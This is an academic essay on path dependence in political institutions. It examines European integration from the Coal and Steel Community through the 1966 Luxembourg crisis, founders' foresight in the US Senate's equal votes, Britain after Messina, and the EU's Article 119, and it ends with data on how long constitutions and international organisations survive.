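In *The Uniting of Europe*, the political scientist Haas (1958) used the Coal and Steel Community to study how separate states form one political community. He argued that it had created pressure for further integration. Once the High Authority ran coal and steel, firms and unions would take their demands to it and begin to see their future as tied to its success. Other industries would notice the benefits and ask for the same treatment. Haas called this "spillover" and expected supranational officials, above all Monnet, to encourage it.

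If this is how the Economic Community came about, people who had opposed the earlier body would have changed their minds. Parsons looked for such converts and found none among important French politicians or interest groups. Monnet's position also fits the theory poorly. Moravcsik (2008), in *The European Constitutional Settlement*, reports that Monnet begged the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, to reject the customs union because he thought it had no political content. Monnet wanted communities for atomic energy and transport instead, and supported the common market only after governments had repeatedly turned him down.

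The historian Alan Milward and Moravcsik explain the same events by what governments needed. On Milward's account, French steelmakers depended on German coal, the Americans were about to end the occupation controls, and the Coal and Steel Community offered both a supply of coal and a way to supervise German industry. Moravcsik puts more weight on trade. Exports within Europe grew fastest in the 1950s and early 1960s, before the Economic Community could have had much effect. He concludes that growing trade led governments to want common rules, rather than common rules causing trade to grow.

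This explains well why the six wanted a trade agreement, but not why they wanted the Economic Community. An OEEC agreement or bilateral deals would also have lowered tariffs. French business leaders thought those options safer because governments could delay the cuts, whereas the Community's would be automatic. Limiting the market to the six also gave French businesses little protection from competition, since the French finance ministry calculated in 1955 that 70 per cent of France's imports from OEEC countries already came from the other five.

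The evidence about French farmers is also ambiguous. In his 1998 book, Moravcsik treats their support as decisive. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, point out that the same book quotes a French official who called winning the farmers over "our big political success". That suggests the government was lobbying the farmers at least as much as they were lobbying it. Parsons is a party to this dispute, but Moravcsik himself concedes that without geopolitical worries, governments would probably have agreed on something closer to the free trade area that Britain kept proposing.

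### Parsons on officials who disagreed

Parsons argues that leaders' ideas decided between the options that economic and security needs left open. But people often choose a policy for other reasons and find ideas to justify it afterwards, so he compares people in nearly identical positions. Hervé Alphand, who ran economic cooperation at the French foreign ministry, supported Schuman's plan. His deputy, Olivier Wormser, worked with finance officials to move the coal and steel talks into the OEEC. Both men worked for the same ministry, so neither their jobs nor France's situation with Germany can explain their disagreement.

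One such pair might be a coincidence, so Parsons sets further conditions. The same disagreement has to appear across many parties and offices and last through the final decisions, since colleagues often differ at first and then converge. People must also have explained their views at the time in terms of these ideas, and have had no career reason to disagree. He finds that French politics from 1950 to 1957 largely met these conditions. The main exception was the industry ministry, where officials responsible for coal and steel mostly shared the steel firms' hostility to the plan. Economic interests therefore did predict the views of the people most directly affected, although their opposition failed.

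The method shows that position did not determine opinion. It can't show where the opinions came from, and Parsons accepts that upbringing or wartime experience may lie behind them. He also has to explain how a minority's ideas became policy. He simplifies French opinion into three groups of about equal size, with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
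| Community | Supranational | Confederal | Traditional |
| Confederalists | Confederal | Traditional | Supranational |
| Traditionalists | Traditional | Confederal | Supranational |

In a head-to-head vote, the confederal plan beats each of the other two by two to one. The supranational plan loses to both by the same margin, yet France adopted it in 1951 and again in 1957. According to Parsons, this was possible because deputies never got to vote on the three plans side by side. Deputies kept Schuman and Mollet in office because of other issues, such as social policy and Algeria, and each man negotiated the treaty he wanted before presenting it to them.

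The French Assembly's vote on the Rome treaties in July 1957 shows how much Mollet's leadership mattered. The Assembly approved them by 342 to 239, with only thirty deputies voting in person. About fifty Socialists of the kind who had helped defeat the European army felt unable to reject a treaty so closely identified with Mollet, their leader. At least twenty doubters in the opposition voted yes only to support his stand on Algeria. If the fifty Socialists had voted no, the treaties would have passed by just 292 to 289. If the twenty had joined them, the treaties would have failed by 309 to 272.

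These figures rest on estimates of why people voted as they did, and no poll of deputies ever compared the three plans. French ideas were also not enough on their own, because Adenauer and the Dutch and Belgian governments had to agree. Most Dutch and Belgian leaders preferred a wider and looser trade agreement, but they gave way because they believed France would accept free trade only in a small group with safeguards. Parsons does establish, however, that France could have chosen otherwise, which is the weakest part of the path dependence claim in Haas, Milward and Moravcsik.

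### The Coal and Steel Community's record

In some respects, the High Authority had stronger formal powers than the European Commission has today. It could fine firms, block mergers, forbid subsidies and, if the Council of Ministers declared a "manifest crisis", set production quotas. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call the organisation mainly a "paper tiger" after comparing these powers with what happened over the next fifty years.

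The common market for coal opened in February 1953, when there were no tariffs or quotas left to remove. The French government kept controlling steel prices, although the treaty forbade it. The treaty also required firms to charge their published prices, but by 1954 most were ignoring this rule. The High Authority responded by letting them deviate by up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian steelmakers challenged this at the Court of Justice and won. Alter and Steinberg remark that only the High Authority was really held to the rules.

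The High Authority was no stricter about competition. Kaiser finds in *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration* that it had examined 104 proposed mergers by 1958 and prohibited none. When steelmakers formed a cartel in 1953 to fix their export prices, Monnet, by then its president, decided that the treaty didn't seem to rule the cartel out. Many of the officials had learned their trade in such arrangements. Tony Rollman, the director for steel, had worked for the International Steel Cartel in the 1930s. Kaiser argues that prewar habits continued inside an institution that Monnet had meant to break with them. The steel industry may thus be an example of path dependence that began decades before 1950.

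Haas expected governments to rely on the High Authority more as they saw it succeed. When a glut of coal hit Europe in 1959, the High Authority asked them to declare a manifest crisis, and Germany, France and Italy refused. Governments turned down a French request over steel in 1975 but agreed in 1981, after years of falling demand and expensive national rescues. The Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, then imposed quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products. Many observers now expected governments to hand over more power, but when steel slumped again in the early 1990s, governments refused to give the Commission similar powers.

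The early 1980s are the fairest test of Haas's theory, because by then industry and workers had strong European associations that bargained directly with the Commission, as he thought spillover required. Even so, the intervention in those years did not make the next one more likely. The Court's caseload is also evidence against the theory. The Court heard 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963, but only five or six a year on average over the rest of the 1960s.

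Alter and Steinberg's main explanation is that the problem the founders had in mind disappeared. The founders had feared that scarce coal and steel would give Germany power over its neighbours, but American coal became cheap and plentiful, shipping costs fell, and German steelmakers were in no position to dominate Europe. Firms and governments had little reason to build their plans around the High Authority, so leaving it behind never became difficult.

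The founders of the Coal and Steel Community limited its treaty to fifty years. In 1991 the Commission announced that it would let the treaty expire on schedule, governments gladly agreed, and the Community ended almost unnoticed in 2002. Its expiry is strong evidence that an early institution need not entrench itself. But governments could let the treaty go partly because the wider common market had already absorbed the Community's competition policy and trade negotiations, so the expiry doesn't show that Europe could easily have gone back to separate rules for coal and steel.

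Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's weakness may even have helped, because governments found further integration easier to accept once they had seen that ministers could restrain the Authority. This reverses Haas's argument that success encouraged the next step. It is plausible, but they quote no negotiator who reasoned this way.

### The design that survived

The first step clearly shaped later ones in the design of European institutions. The Coal and Steel Community had four main institutions: an executive, a council of ministers, an assembly of parliamentarians and a court. The Economic Community had the same four, and the European Union still has them, although it has added others.

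Pierre Pescatore, a lawyer who took part in the Rome negotiations and later became a judge at the Court, writes in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification* (2002) that the negotiators naturally took the older treaty as their model because it still bound the same six countries. They also had four years' experience of running it, and the staff of its council could immediately serve as a secretariat for the talks. These are the set-up costs and learning that North saw as sources of increasing returns. A new design would have needed new staff and new legal drafting.

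The negotiators copied selectively. They refused to give the new Commission the High Authority's general duty to ensure that the treaty's aims were achieved, and they dropped a clause on its power to act in international relations. The High Authority could fine firms and withhold money, whereas the Commission could only ask the Court to declare that a government had broken the rules. Governments therefore kept the four institutions but moved much of the power to the Council. They also gave the new treaty no expiry date.

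The Rome negotiators copied a clause from the Coal and Steel treaty that came to matter far more than anyone could have predicted from its record. It let national courts ask the European Court whether a decision of the High Authority was valid. According to Pescatore, no court used this procedure while the Coal and Steel Community remained a separate organisation. The negotiators extended the procedure to questions about what the Rome treaty meant. In the 1960s, the European Court used cases referred this way to establish that European law takes precedence over national law.

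The power that European judges gained is the best evidence from the period for Pierson's view that governments lose control of what they create. Moravcsik accepts that the drafters of the Rome treaty did not intend this, though he sees little sign that it changed the general course of integration. The judges had their own authority under the treaty, and they needed the cooperation of national courts. Pierson himself thinks Haas and his followers usually exaggerate how far European officials can act against governments.

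### De Gaulle and the crisis of 1965–66

Charles de Gaulle, the leading traditionalist, returned to power in May 1958, five months after the Economic Community began. The year before, he had told an ally who was attacking the Rome treaties not to bother, because "we will tear up those treaties" once back in office. Instead he kept them and carried out the tariff cuts on time. If even a committed opponent kept the Community, either it must already have been hard to abandon or it served French interests regardless of who had created it.

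Parsons argues for the first explanation. De Gaulle wanted German support for a Europe independent of the United States, and he wanted to keep Britain out of it. When he met Adenauer in September 1958, Adenauer made his support conditional on France honouring the Economic Community treaty. Britain had already excluded itself by refusing to join the Community. Before the treaty was signed in 1957, Adenauer could not have set that condition, and de Gaulle would not have chosen a supranational market for either purpose. Once the treaty existed, keeping it was the easiest way for de Gaulle to achieve both.

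Moravcsik thinks commercial interests were more important. French government records show a constant concern with finding export markets for farm produce, which de Gaulle called France's most important problem apart from Algeria. This is convincing for the 1960s, since de Gaulle fought hard for a common agricultural policy. It fits 1958 less well, because French farmers then still preferred bilateral contracts. De Gaulle's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told Parsons that economic arguments persuaded the general only gradually and that his main reasons were political.

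The agricultural policy also shows how one agreement made another possible. The German government did not want to pay for French farm surpluses. From 1961 de Gaulle repeatedly threatened to wreck the common market, which German industry valued, unless the German government gave way. He could hardly have made such a threat over the OEEC, a looser trade agreement, because leaving it would have done much less damage.

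In 1965 the Commission proposed a new way of funding the farm policy that would have given itself and the assembly more power. The Rome treaty also provided for more majority voting in the Council from January 1966, so France would soon risk being outvoted on subjects it had been able to veto. De Gaulle withdrew his ministers from Council meetings for six months. The other five governments could have given in, gone on without France or insisted on the treaty as written.

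In January 1966 the six met in Luxembourg and recorded their disagreement over majority voting. France maintained that ministers had to keep talking until everyone agreed when very important national interests were at stake. The other five did not accept this, but for many years the Council usually avoided outvoting a government on such matters. The treaty's wording stayed the same, as the UN Charter's had when abstentions stopped counting as vetoes. According to Kaiser, the atmosphere remained so tense that the High Authority did not dare to act against an illegal steel cartel that year.

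The crisis only partly supports the argument that governments lose control, because membership had become hard to reverse much sooner than the voting rule had. France stayed in a community that its president had opposed, which suggests that leaving had become harder. But eight years after the treaty took effect, France also recovered much of its veto without its partners' formal consent.

### Which steps were path dependent

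The three tests that the European Parliament's seat in Strasbourg passed give mixed results for the steps between 1948 and 1966.

| Step | Was there a real alternative? | Was the choice open? | Did reversal become harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEEC and Council of Europe, 1948–49 | Yes, two-country deals | Partly; American aid required cooperation | Little sign of it; governments worked around both |
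| Coal and Steel Community, 1951 | Yes, an OEEC scheme or the Ruhr Authority | Yes | At first, but not for long |
| European Defence Community, 1952–54 | Yes, NATO or a looser body with Britain | Yes | It never took effect |
| Economic Community, 1957 | Yes, an OEEC trade area or two-country deals | Yes | Yes, from 1958 |
| The four institutions, 1951–57 | Yes, though negotiators had a model to hand | Yes | Yes |
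| Luxembourg settlement, 1966 | Yes, majority voting as written | Partly; France could paralyse the Council | For a time; majority voting spread again from the 1980s |

Once Schuman had given up the Ruhr controls, nobody could easily restore them, and French talk of moving coal and steel to the OEEC died away. The 1951 decision therefore closed off alternatives within that sector, but it did not stop France from rejecting the European army in 1954 or confederal plans from reviving immediately afterwards. This is why Parsons says that path dependence helped to lock in the Economic Community after 1958 but did not produce it.

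He probably overstates this a little. The Coal and Steel Community may not have changed anyone's mind, but its membership determined who attended the meeting at Messina. Only ministers from its six members met there, so Britain was absent. Had the same discussion begun in the OEEC, sixteen governments would have taken part, including Britain's, which rejected supranational bodies on principle. Choosing a small group in 1950 therefore made it easier to agree on a small, supranational market in 1957, although agreement was still far from certain.

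The order of events mattered a good deal in the late 1950s. In 1957 the French economy was weak, and Germany accepted a managed market of six because it thought France would agree to nothing wider. At the end of 1958 de Gaulle devalued the franc by 17.5 per cent, and France soon became the fastest-growing economy on the continent. Moravcsik agrees that the devaluation made French business much keener on free trade. If it had come before the treaty, France would have had less need of safeguards and Germany less reason to concede them. Order mattered for the farm policy too. Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer in 1963, had opposed a market limited to the six and would have been unlikely to accept the policy if Adenauer had not already committed Germany to it.

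Some outcomes would probably have been similar whatever the order of the first steps. West Germany would have rearmed within a western alliance, because the United States insisted on it and every proposed framework allowed for it. Trade would have grown too, since it roughly doubled within western Europe between 1953 and 1957, before the Rome treaty took effect. Most estimates attribute only a modest part of the postwar increase to policy changes.

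The best-supported counterfactual is that without French insistence on a small supranational group, the six would have entered the 1960s with a looser trade agreement. Parsons and Moravcsik disagree about most of the causes but describe much the same alternative, in which tariffs would have come down across a wider area that included Britain and governments would have left agriculture to separate deals. Parsons reaches this conclusion by imagining France under confederalist leaders, and Moravcsik by removing concerns about security and European unity. De Gaulle probably would not have created the Economic Community himself, given his views before 1958 and how quickly the French economy recovered.

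The evidence about other paths Europe might have taken is much weaker. Many observers believed that the European army could have won a vote in early 1952, before the French coalition broke up. This is credible because the same deputies had just approved the Coal and Steel Community, though sharing an army was a much larger step than sharing steel. We can only guess whether governments would then have built a common market around the army or felt no need for one. Parsons also declines to claim that Europe took the only possible route to something like the present Union. Governments had new reasons to cooperate in the 1970s and 1980s, and might have built strong common institutions then even if they had chosen weak ones in the 1950s.

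## What people at the time foresaw

The six foreign ministers of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) met at Messina in June 1955. Their *Resolution adopted by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs of the Member States* (1955) calls for a united Europe with common institutions and a common market. Few people took this seriously. Within days the *New Statesman*, in an article that CVCE (2006) reproduces, dismissed the objectives as "pious, but vague" and reported a belief that "Little Europe" would not survive the defeat of the European army. Rollings (2009) thinks the path from Messina to the Rome treaty looks clear only in hindsight.

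The Six therefore wanted something that hardly anyone expected. What founders expected, as well as what they wanted, bears on the dispute between Moravcsik and Pierson. If founders foresaw a rule's lasting effects, its survival looks like design. If they didn't, it looks more like Pierson's picture of governments losing control of what they create. Effects can be of four kinds:

- Foreseen and wanted: the people who adopted the rule expected the effect and were trying to bring it about.
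- Foreseen and accepted as a price: they expected the effect and disliked it, but agreed to it in exchange for something else.
- Seen but discounted: someone pointed the effect out, but the people deciding thought it too unlikely or too distant to matter.
- Not foreseen: no known record from the time shows anyone expecting it.

A rule can belong to different kinds for different people, since one side's aim is often the other side's price.

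### Evidence written before the outcome

Memoirs are poor evidence of foresight because their writers know what happened next. In the best-known story about Britain and Messina, Russell Bretherton, the British representative in the talks that followed, stood up and announced that the treaty had no chance of being agreed and, if agreed, no chance of being ratified. The French delegate Jean-François Deniau tells the story in his memoir, which The Independent's *Historical Notes* retells. The speech lists, in order, the steps that the Six went on to complete, which makes the story suspicious. *Plan G* (1998), an article on British policy, reports that Bretherton and Robert Rothschild, an aide to the talks' chairman, Paul-Henri Spaak, disagreed in a 1981 radio programme about how Bretherton had left. Letters, minutes and cabinet papers from 1955 are safer evidence.

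Even records from the time need checking. *A Concise Guide to the Records of the Federal Constitutional Convention* (Maggs, 2018) considers six common grounds for doubting claims based on the records of the American convention of 1787, and finds some merit in each. The fullest record is Madison's notes, parts of which he later corrected from the official journal. But Rufus King of Massachusetts also took notes, and *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787* records Madison warning on 7 July that equal votes in the Senate would let a minority withhold its consent from necessary measures until the majority gave in. Madison's own notes show him making the same argument a week later, so he probably didn't invent it after the convention.

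### Equal votes in the Senate

The convention met to reform a confederation in which every state had one vote. Delegates from large states wanted seats in both chambers of the new Congress to follow population, while small states wanted equal votes in at least one. On 30 June James Wilson of Pennsylvania calculated that equal votes would let seven of the thirteen states, with less than a third of the people, overrule the other six, according to the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*. The delegates then split, five states to five with Georgia divided, and sent the question to a committee from which nobody expected much, according to the National Park Service's *Equal votes in the Senate?* The committee recommended giving states equal votes in the Senate and, as a concession to the large states, giving the House of Representatives the sole right to originate money bills.

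On 14 July 1787, Madison listed five objections to giving the states equal votes in the Senate. A minority of the people could block what the majority wanted, demand concessions in return for agreeing to necessary laws, and use the Senate's special powers, such as its role in appointments, to impose its own choices. The problem would grow with every new state. Equal votes would also prolong the northern states' advantage over the southern ones, an advantage he expected population growth to reduce.

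Wilson said he would worry less about an error that time would correct, but he called this one "perpetual". Roger Sherman of Connecticut saw no probability that new states would ever outnumber the existing ones, and thought the possibility too remote to consider. New states came to outnumber the original thirteen in 1845, when Florida became the twenty-seventh state.

Madison was right that the imbalance would grow. The 26 smallest states, a majority of the fifty, had just under 18 per cent of the states' population at the 2020 census. But he misjudged which region would benefit. The North's population grew faster than the South's, so equal representation in the Senate came to protect the slave-holding states. In 1819, for instance, the House voted to restrict slavery in Missouri and the Senate refused.

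The convention adopted equal votes for the states in the Senate on 16 July 1787, by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. In February 1788 Madison had to defend them in public. *The Federalist 62*, a newspaper essay attributed to him, makes little attempt to show that equality is just. It advises the large states to "embrace the lesser evil", because the small states would not accept a plan that suited the large ones better. Madison did see an advantage in requiring a majority of the states as well as a majority of the people for every law, since he thought American governments passed too many laws, but he admitted that this check might sometimes do harm. He was writing for a campaign and had every reason to hide his doubts, so his still calling the arrangement an evil is good evidence that he hadn't changed his mind.

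The clause that protects the states' equal votes in the Senate from amendment came up on 15 September, two days before the signing. Sherman feared that three quarters of the states might abolish particular states or take away their equality in the Senate. Madison replied, by his own account in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, that if the convention began with such special provisos, every state would insist on one. Sherman's proposal, which also covered the states' internal affairs, lost by eight states to three. He then moved to delete Article V, which governs amendments, and lost again. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania suggested protecting only the equal votes in the Senate. The delegates accepted this without debate, prompted by what Madison called "the circulating murmurs of the small States".

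Under that clause, no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* finds that the clause drew no special attention during ratification, and that nobody has settled whether an amendment could get round it by moving the Senate's powers to the House. Despite the lack of debate, the delegates probably realised what they were making permanent, since Wilson had called equality a perpetual error two months before the clause existed. The small states foresaw the effect and wanted it, and the large states accepted it to get a stronger union.

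Three delegates explained on the same day why they would not sign the Constitution. George Mason of Virginia was sure that the government would end in either monarchy or "a tyrannical aristocracy". He also thought that if it became oppressive, Congress would never let the people have proper amendments. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected, among other things, to courts that could try civil cases without juries. Edmund Randolph, also of Virginia, complained of "indefinite and dangerous power" and wanted a second convention to consider the states' amendments. Every state voted against a second convention. Mason was too pessimistic about amendments, at least at first, since Congress proposed the Bill of Rights in 1789, which included the right to a jury in civil cases.

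### Britain and the Messina talks

Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, told Parliament on 4 July 1955 that Britain would join the studies that followed Messina "without prior commitment" (Hansard, 1955). The government sent Bretherton, an under-secretary at the Board of Trade. CVCE's *The Intergovernmental Committee established by the Messina Conference* reports that the British thought the committee was very unlikely to succeed and did not much want it to. Even so, they feared that a common market might gradually lead to political federation, according to CVCE's *The position adopted by the United Kingdom*.

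The archival references in *Plan G* show that between 20 and 23 September ministers and senior officials were exchanging letters about withdrawal, a month before an interdepartmental working group reported on 24 October. On 1 November a committee of officials advised that an attempt to move the Six's scheme into the OEEC "had no chance of success", but ministers tried it anyway.

On 18 November the British Government (1955) sent the German government an informal note and asked it not to tell the other five governments. Britain said it could not reconcile a common market with its economic and political ties to the Commonwealth, or with its policy of freeing trade worldwide. It warned that the plan might divide western Europe into two groups, and proposed that the OEEC discuss it. Spaak regarded this as a diversion, and the Six went on without Britain.

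It was reasonable in 1955 to expect the Six to fail. The French Assembly had rejected the European army the year before, and the common market survived partly because President Coty unexpectedly made Guy Mollet prime minister in 1956. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so the Six's success doesn't prove that the estimate was bad. The more serious mistake was to have no policy ready in case they succeeded. Officials had also told ministers on 1 November that their alternative would fail, which makes it hard to excuse the ministers entirely.

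Gowland, Turner and Wright, in *Agonizing reappraisal 1956–72*, find that within months Treasury officials were wondering whether Britain might have to move closer to Europe to save itself. On 16 January 1956, however, one senior Treasury official still assumed that the common market would fail, and on 1 February Macmillan, by then chancellor of the exchequer, complained about this attitude. A new working group began substantive work in March. By September the cabinet was discussing Plan G, a free trade area for industrial goods that would include the Six and leave Britain free to set its own tariffs on imports from elsewhere. Macmillan announced it that autumn, less than a year after Bretherton left the talks.

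Plan G came too late to stop the Six, if that was its aim. *Britain, the Division of Western Europe and the Creation of EFTA, 1955–1963* (Broad and Griffiths, 2022) follows the negotiations until a French veto ended them in late 1958. Britain and six other countries then formed the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), but within months some members wanted to leave. In the summer of 1960 British officials were studying the consequences of signing the Rome treaty. Britain applied to join the Six in 1961, and de Gaulle vetoed the application in 1963. Western Europe had split into the two groups that the British had warned about in their note, with Britain leading one of them.

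Historians disagree about whether Britain missed an opportunity by staying out of the common market. Capannoli, in *Nessuna occasione mancata* ("No missed opportunity"), argues that it didn't, given conditions at the time. The Commonwealth mattered a great deal to British trade, and joining would have meant giving up a system of preferences that other governments relied on. Adamthwaite attributes Britain's later application to fear that a united Europe under French leadership would have more power than Britain, but that fear does not appear in the 1955 note. Ministers had compared the common market with Britain's existing ties but gave less thought to what Britain would lose by staying out if the market succeeded.

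### Equal pay in the Rome treaty

Article 119 of the Rome treaty required each member state to apply the principle of equal pay for men and women doing equal work. The French government's motives were mainly economic. OFCE's *The Treaty of Rome and equality* explains that France already had equal pay legislation and some of its partners, including Germany, did not, so foreign firms could undercut French ones by paying women less. France had wanted its partners to harmonise their social policies much more widely. According to Pierson, Germany won that argument, France received Article 119 as a face-saving concession, and the governments did not expect the article to have much effect.

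The Treaty of Rome's article on equal pay had very little effect for almost two decades. In the 1970s, as women's movements grew stronger, politicians looked for a cheap symbolic response, and the Council of Ministers adopted several directives on equal treatment. Catherine Hoskyns, whom Pierson quotes, interviewed national officials and found that those who negotiated the directives "had no idea what force they would prove to have". Such interviews have the same weakness as memoirs, because officials who have agreed to something expensive have a reason to plead ignorance.

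A forecast by an outside expert is better evidence. According to *Gender equality and social policy after Defrenne*, the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund thought it "unlikely" that Article 119 would become enforceable against private employers. Gabrielle Defrenne, an air hostess, brought the case that proved him wrong. She sued the Belgian airline Sabena because male colleagues earned more for the same work. A Brussels tribunal dismissed her claims in December 1970. In April 1975, according to the judgment reproduced by CVCE, an appeal court asked the European Court of Justice whether Article 119 gave workers rights directly. It could ask this because the Rome negotiators had extended the referral procedure to questions about the treaty's meaning.

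In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that national courts must protect workers from direct pay discrimination by public and private employers alike, as XpertHR's *Defrenne v Sabena* summarises. The judgment, *Defrenne v Société anonyme belge de navigation aérienne Sabena* (1976), limited the cost by ruling out claims for earlier pay periods, except from workers who had already started proceedings. Two years later, in another case Defrenne had brought, the Court refused to extend the equal pay article beyond pay. But it declared that ending sex discrimination was a general principle of Community law, as CVCE's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Defrenne, Case 149/77* reports.

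The effects on national law were large. An Irish parliamentary committee, quoted by Pierson, credited the Community with ending the rule that women lost their jobs on marriage and with introducing maternity leave, changes it thought might otherwise have taken decades. The governments pushed back hard only once. In the *Barber* case, the Court required equal retirement ages in occupational pensions. Estimates of the cost of applying the ruling to past service reached 40 billion pounds in Britain and 35 billion marks in Germany. After intense lobbying, the governments unanimously added a protocol to the Maastricht treaty that limited claims for past service but left the rule in place for the future.

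The French negotiators wanted and expected Article 119 to make competition fairer. Neither they nor their partners seem to have foreseen that an air hostess could sue her employer under it.

### Canada's strong central government

Canada's founders also gave away more power than they realised. They wanted a strong central government, and the constitution of 1867 gave its parliament control of trade, banking, criminal law and every subject not reserved for the provinces, along with an unlimited power to tax. The central government could also annul provincial laws. John A. Macdonald, the federation's main designer, told the legislature of the Province of Canada in February 1865 that the plan gave the centre all the great subjects of legislation, and he thought this avoided the weakness that had split the United States. He would have preferred a single government with no provinces, but French-speaking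 Lower Canada and the Atlantic colonies would not accept one.

The provinces received hospitals, charities, schools and what the constitution called "property and civil rights". These responsibilities grew enormously once governments began to provide health care and insure people against unemployment. Judges in London, who heard final appeals from Canada until 1949, also interpreted the provinces' powers broadly. In 1937 they struck down a national unemployment insurance scheme, and the central government needed a constitutional amendment to create one.

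Macdonald thus knew which powers he was conceding and accepted the loss, but he badly underestimated how much those powers would come to matter. Better drafting would hardly have helped, since he would have needed to foresee the welfare state, but an easier way to move tasks between governments might have helped.

### Intended design and lost control

Of these cases, the Senate best supports the view that institutions are deliberately designed. Both sides described the main effect of equal votes before adopting them, and the small states got the protection they wanted. But opponents can understand a rule well and still be unable to control it. Madison predicted a growing imbalance and had to accept equal votes anyway, and the bargain also bound later citizens of large states, who had no part in making it.

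Article 119 fits Pierson's account better. In a passage Pierson quotes, Moravcsik himself doubted that every government would, at the time he was writing, consent to the powers the Court had acquired. The Barber protocol shows that governments could still overrule the judges by unanimous agreement, though it took the prospect of an enormous cost to bring that about. Pierson thinks such reversals will be rare, partly because few politicians want to be seen opposing equal pay.

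British policy after Messina is harder to use as evidence for either side. British interests in the Commonwealth hardly changed between November 1955 and September 1956, and Plan G still tried to protect them. The biggest change was in the government's estimate of whether the Six would succeed. That is compatible with Moravcsik's view that governments pursue stable economic interests, provided they can do so on a bad forecast. The leaders of the Six had openly wanted the common market, which fits Parsons's view that their ideas explain it.

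Founders seem to best predict the effects of rules that fix a number, such as two senators for each state, because they can count who gains. They do worse with broad principles that judges will apply, and with lists of tasks whose importance may change. Four cases are too few to establish this, but it would explain why both theories have good examples.

### False alarms

These cases are also a biased sample, because people study foundings whose consequences became famous. Warnings can be selected in the same way. Suppose the opponents of a new constitution make 40 predictions and four come true. If later writers quote all four but only one of the 36 failures, the opponents will appear to have been right 80 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

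One way to reduce the bias is to take every clear forecast from a single day, whether or not it came true. The Quill Project's record of 14 July 1787 contains at least seven.

| Delegate | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Madison | Each new state will worsen the imbalance in the Senate | Right in direction |
| Madison | Population growth will bring North and South towards balance | Wrong; the North pulled ahead |
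| Sherman | New states will probably never outnumber the old | Wrong from 1845 |
| Gerry | Western states will gain power and drain the East's wealth | They gained power, but the East stayed rich |
| King | Massachusetts will never accept equal votes | Wrong; it ratified in February 1788 |
| King | A government not founded on just principles cannot last | Wrong so far, if equal votes are unjust |
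| Caleb Strong (Massachusetts) | Without a compromise the union will soon dissolve | Untestable, since they compromised |

Only one of the seven forecasts in the table was clearly right, and it is the one modern critics of the Senate are most likely to quote. Madison made both the best forecast and one of the worst in the same speech.

Some warnings are hard to judge. Mason set no date for the monarchy or aristocracy he predicted, so nobody can say when his prediction failed. Gerry's complaint about juries may have helped produce the amendment that addressed it, in which case his warning helped prevent what it predicted. The label "not foreseen" is also provisional, because it depends on nobody having found a record to the contrary. A single letter from 1957 predicting cases like Defrenne's would move Article 119 into the group of effects that someone foresaw and others discounted.

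## Whether settled institutions can be undone

A founder's mistake does less harm if later generations can reverse it. They can amend an institution through its own procedures, replace it with a new one or withdraw from it. All three happen far more often than talk of lock-in suggests, although a formal reversal may leave much of the old arrangement in place.

### How long constitutions and organisations last

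In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutions across every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. States had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimate that a constitution lasts 17 years on average and that only 19 per cent last 50 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years.

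One account traces most replacements of constitutions to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can accept the limit, get the constitution amended or replace it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s, another Brazilian president wanted a second term, and the constitution survived because he could get one through an amendment, which three fifths of the legislators had to approve in two separate votes.

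If this is typical, constitutions that are easy to amend should last longer, and Elkins and colleagues find that they do. A constitution clearly easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is clearly harder to amend. Constitutions also last longer when a court has the power to interpret them. Public approval by referendum helps them last in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum confers little legitimacy.

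Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second oldest still in force. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that only 14 of more than 900 national constitutions have ever reached the age of 100. But Norwegians have amended theirs 316 times, in 67 different years, and turned a constitutional monarchy in which only property holders and civil servants could vote into a parliamentary democracy. The constitution's age is therefore poor evidence that early choices are hard to undo.

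International organisations also die more often than most scholars assumed. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed, and half of those had died within twenty years of being founded. Deaths rose sharply around the two world wars and again in the 1990s. Organisations with many members or a technical task, such as standardising postal rates, survived best. She concludes that theories of lock-in aren't wrong but may overstate how hard institutions are to replace.

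Path dependence in the narrow sense predicts that reversal becomes less likely as an institution ages. The evidence is mixed. For constitutions, the risk of replacement stays fairly high for decades, with peaks around ages ten and thirty-five, and settles only near fifty. For international organisations, the risk falls after about thirty years. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks this may be because the people who rely on them have invested more in them over time.

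A falling death rate can also arise without path dependence. Suppose half of 100 new organisations are fragile, with a 50 per cent chance of dying in any decade, and half are sturdy, with a 10 per cent chance. In the first decade 30 of the 100 die. Most of these are fragile, so the survivors are sturdier on average, and the death rate falls to 24 per cent in the second decade and 19 per cent in the third, even though no organisation has become harder to abolish. The First World War provides a rough check, because it hit organisations of all ages at once. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 were dead by 1929, and these had been almost the same age on average as the survivors.

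### What the counts miss

A constitution's rules can survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. That is well below the 0.98 they found between a constitution before and after a year of amendments, but it still means a good deal carries over. Law and Whalen (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, used software to measure how much of the text changed in more than 1,000 constitutional changes over fifteen years. Many replacements were minor, and a few amendments rewrote almost everything.

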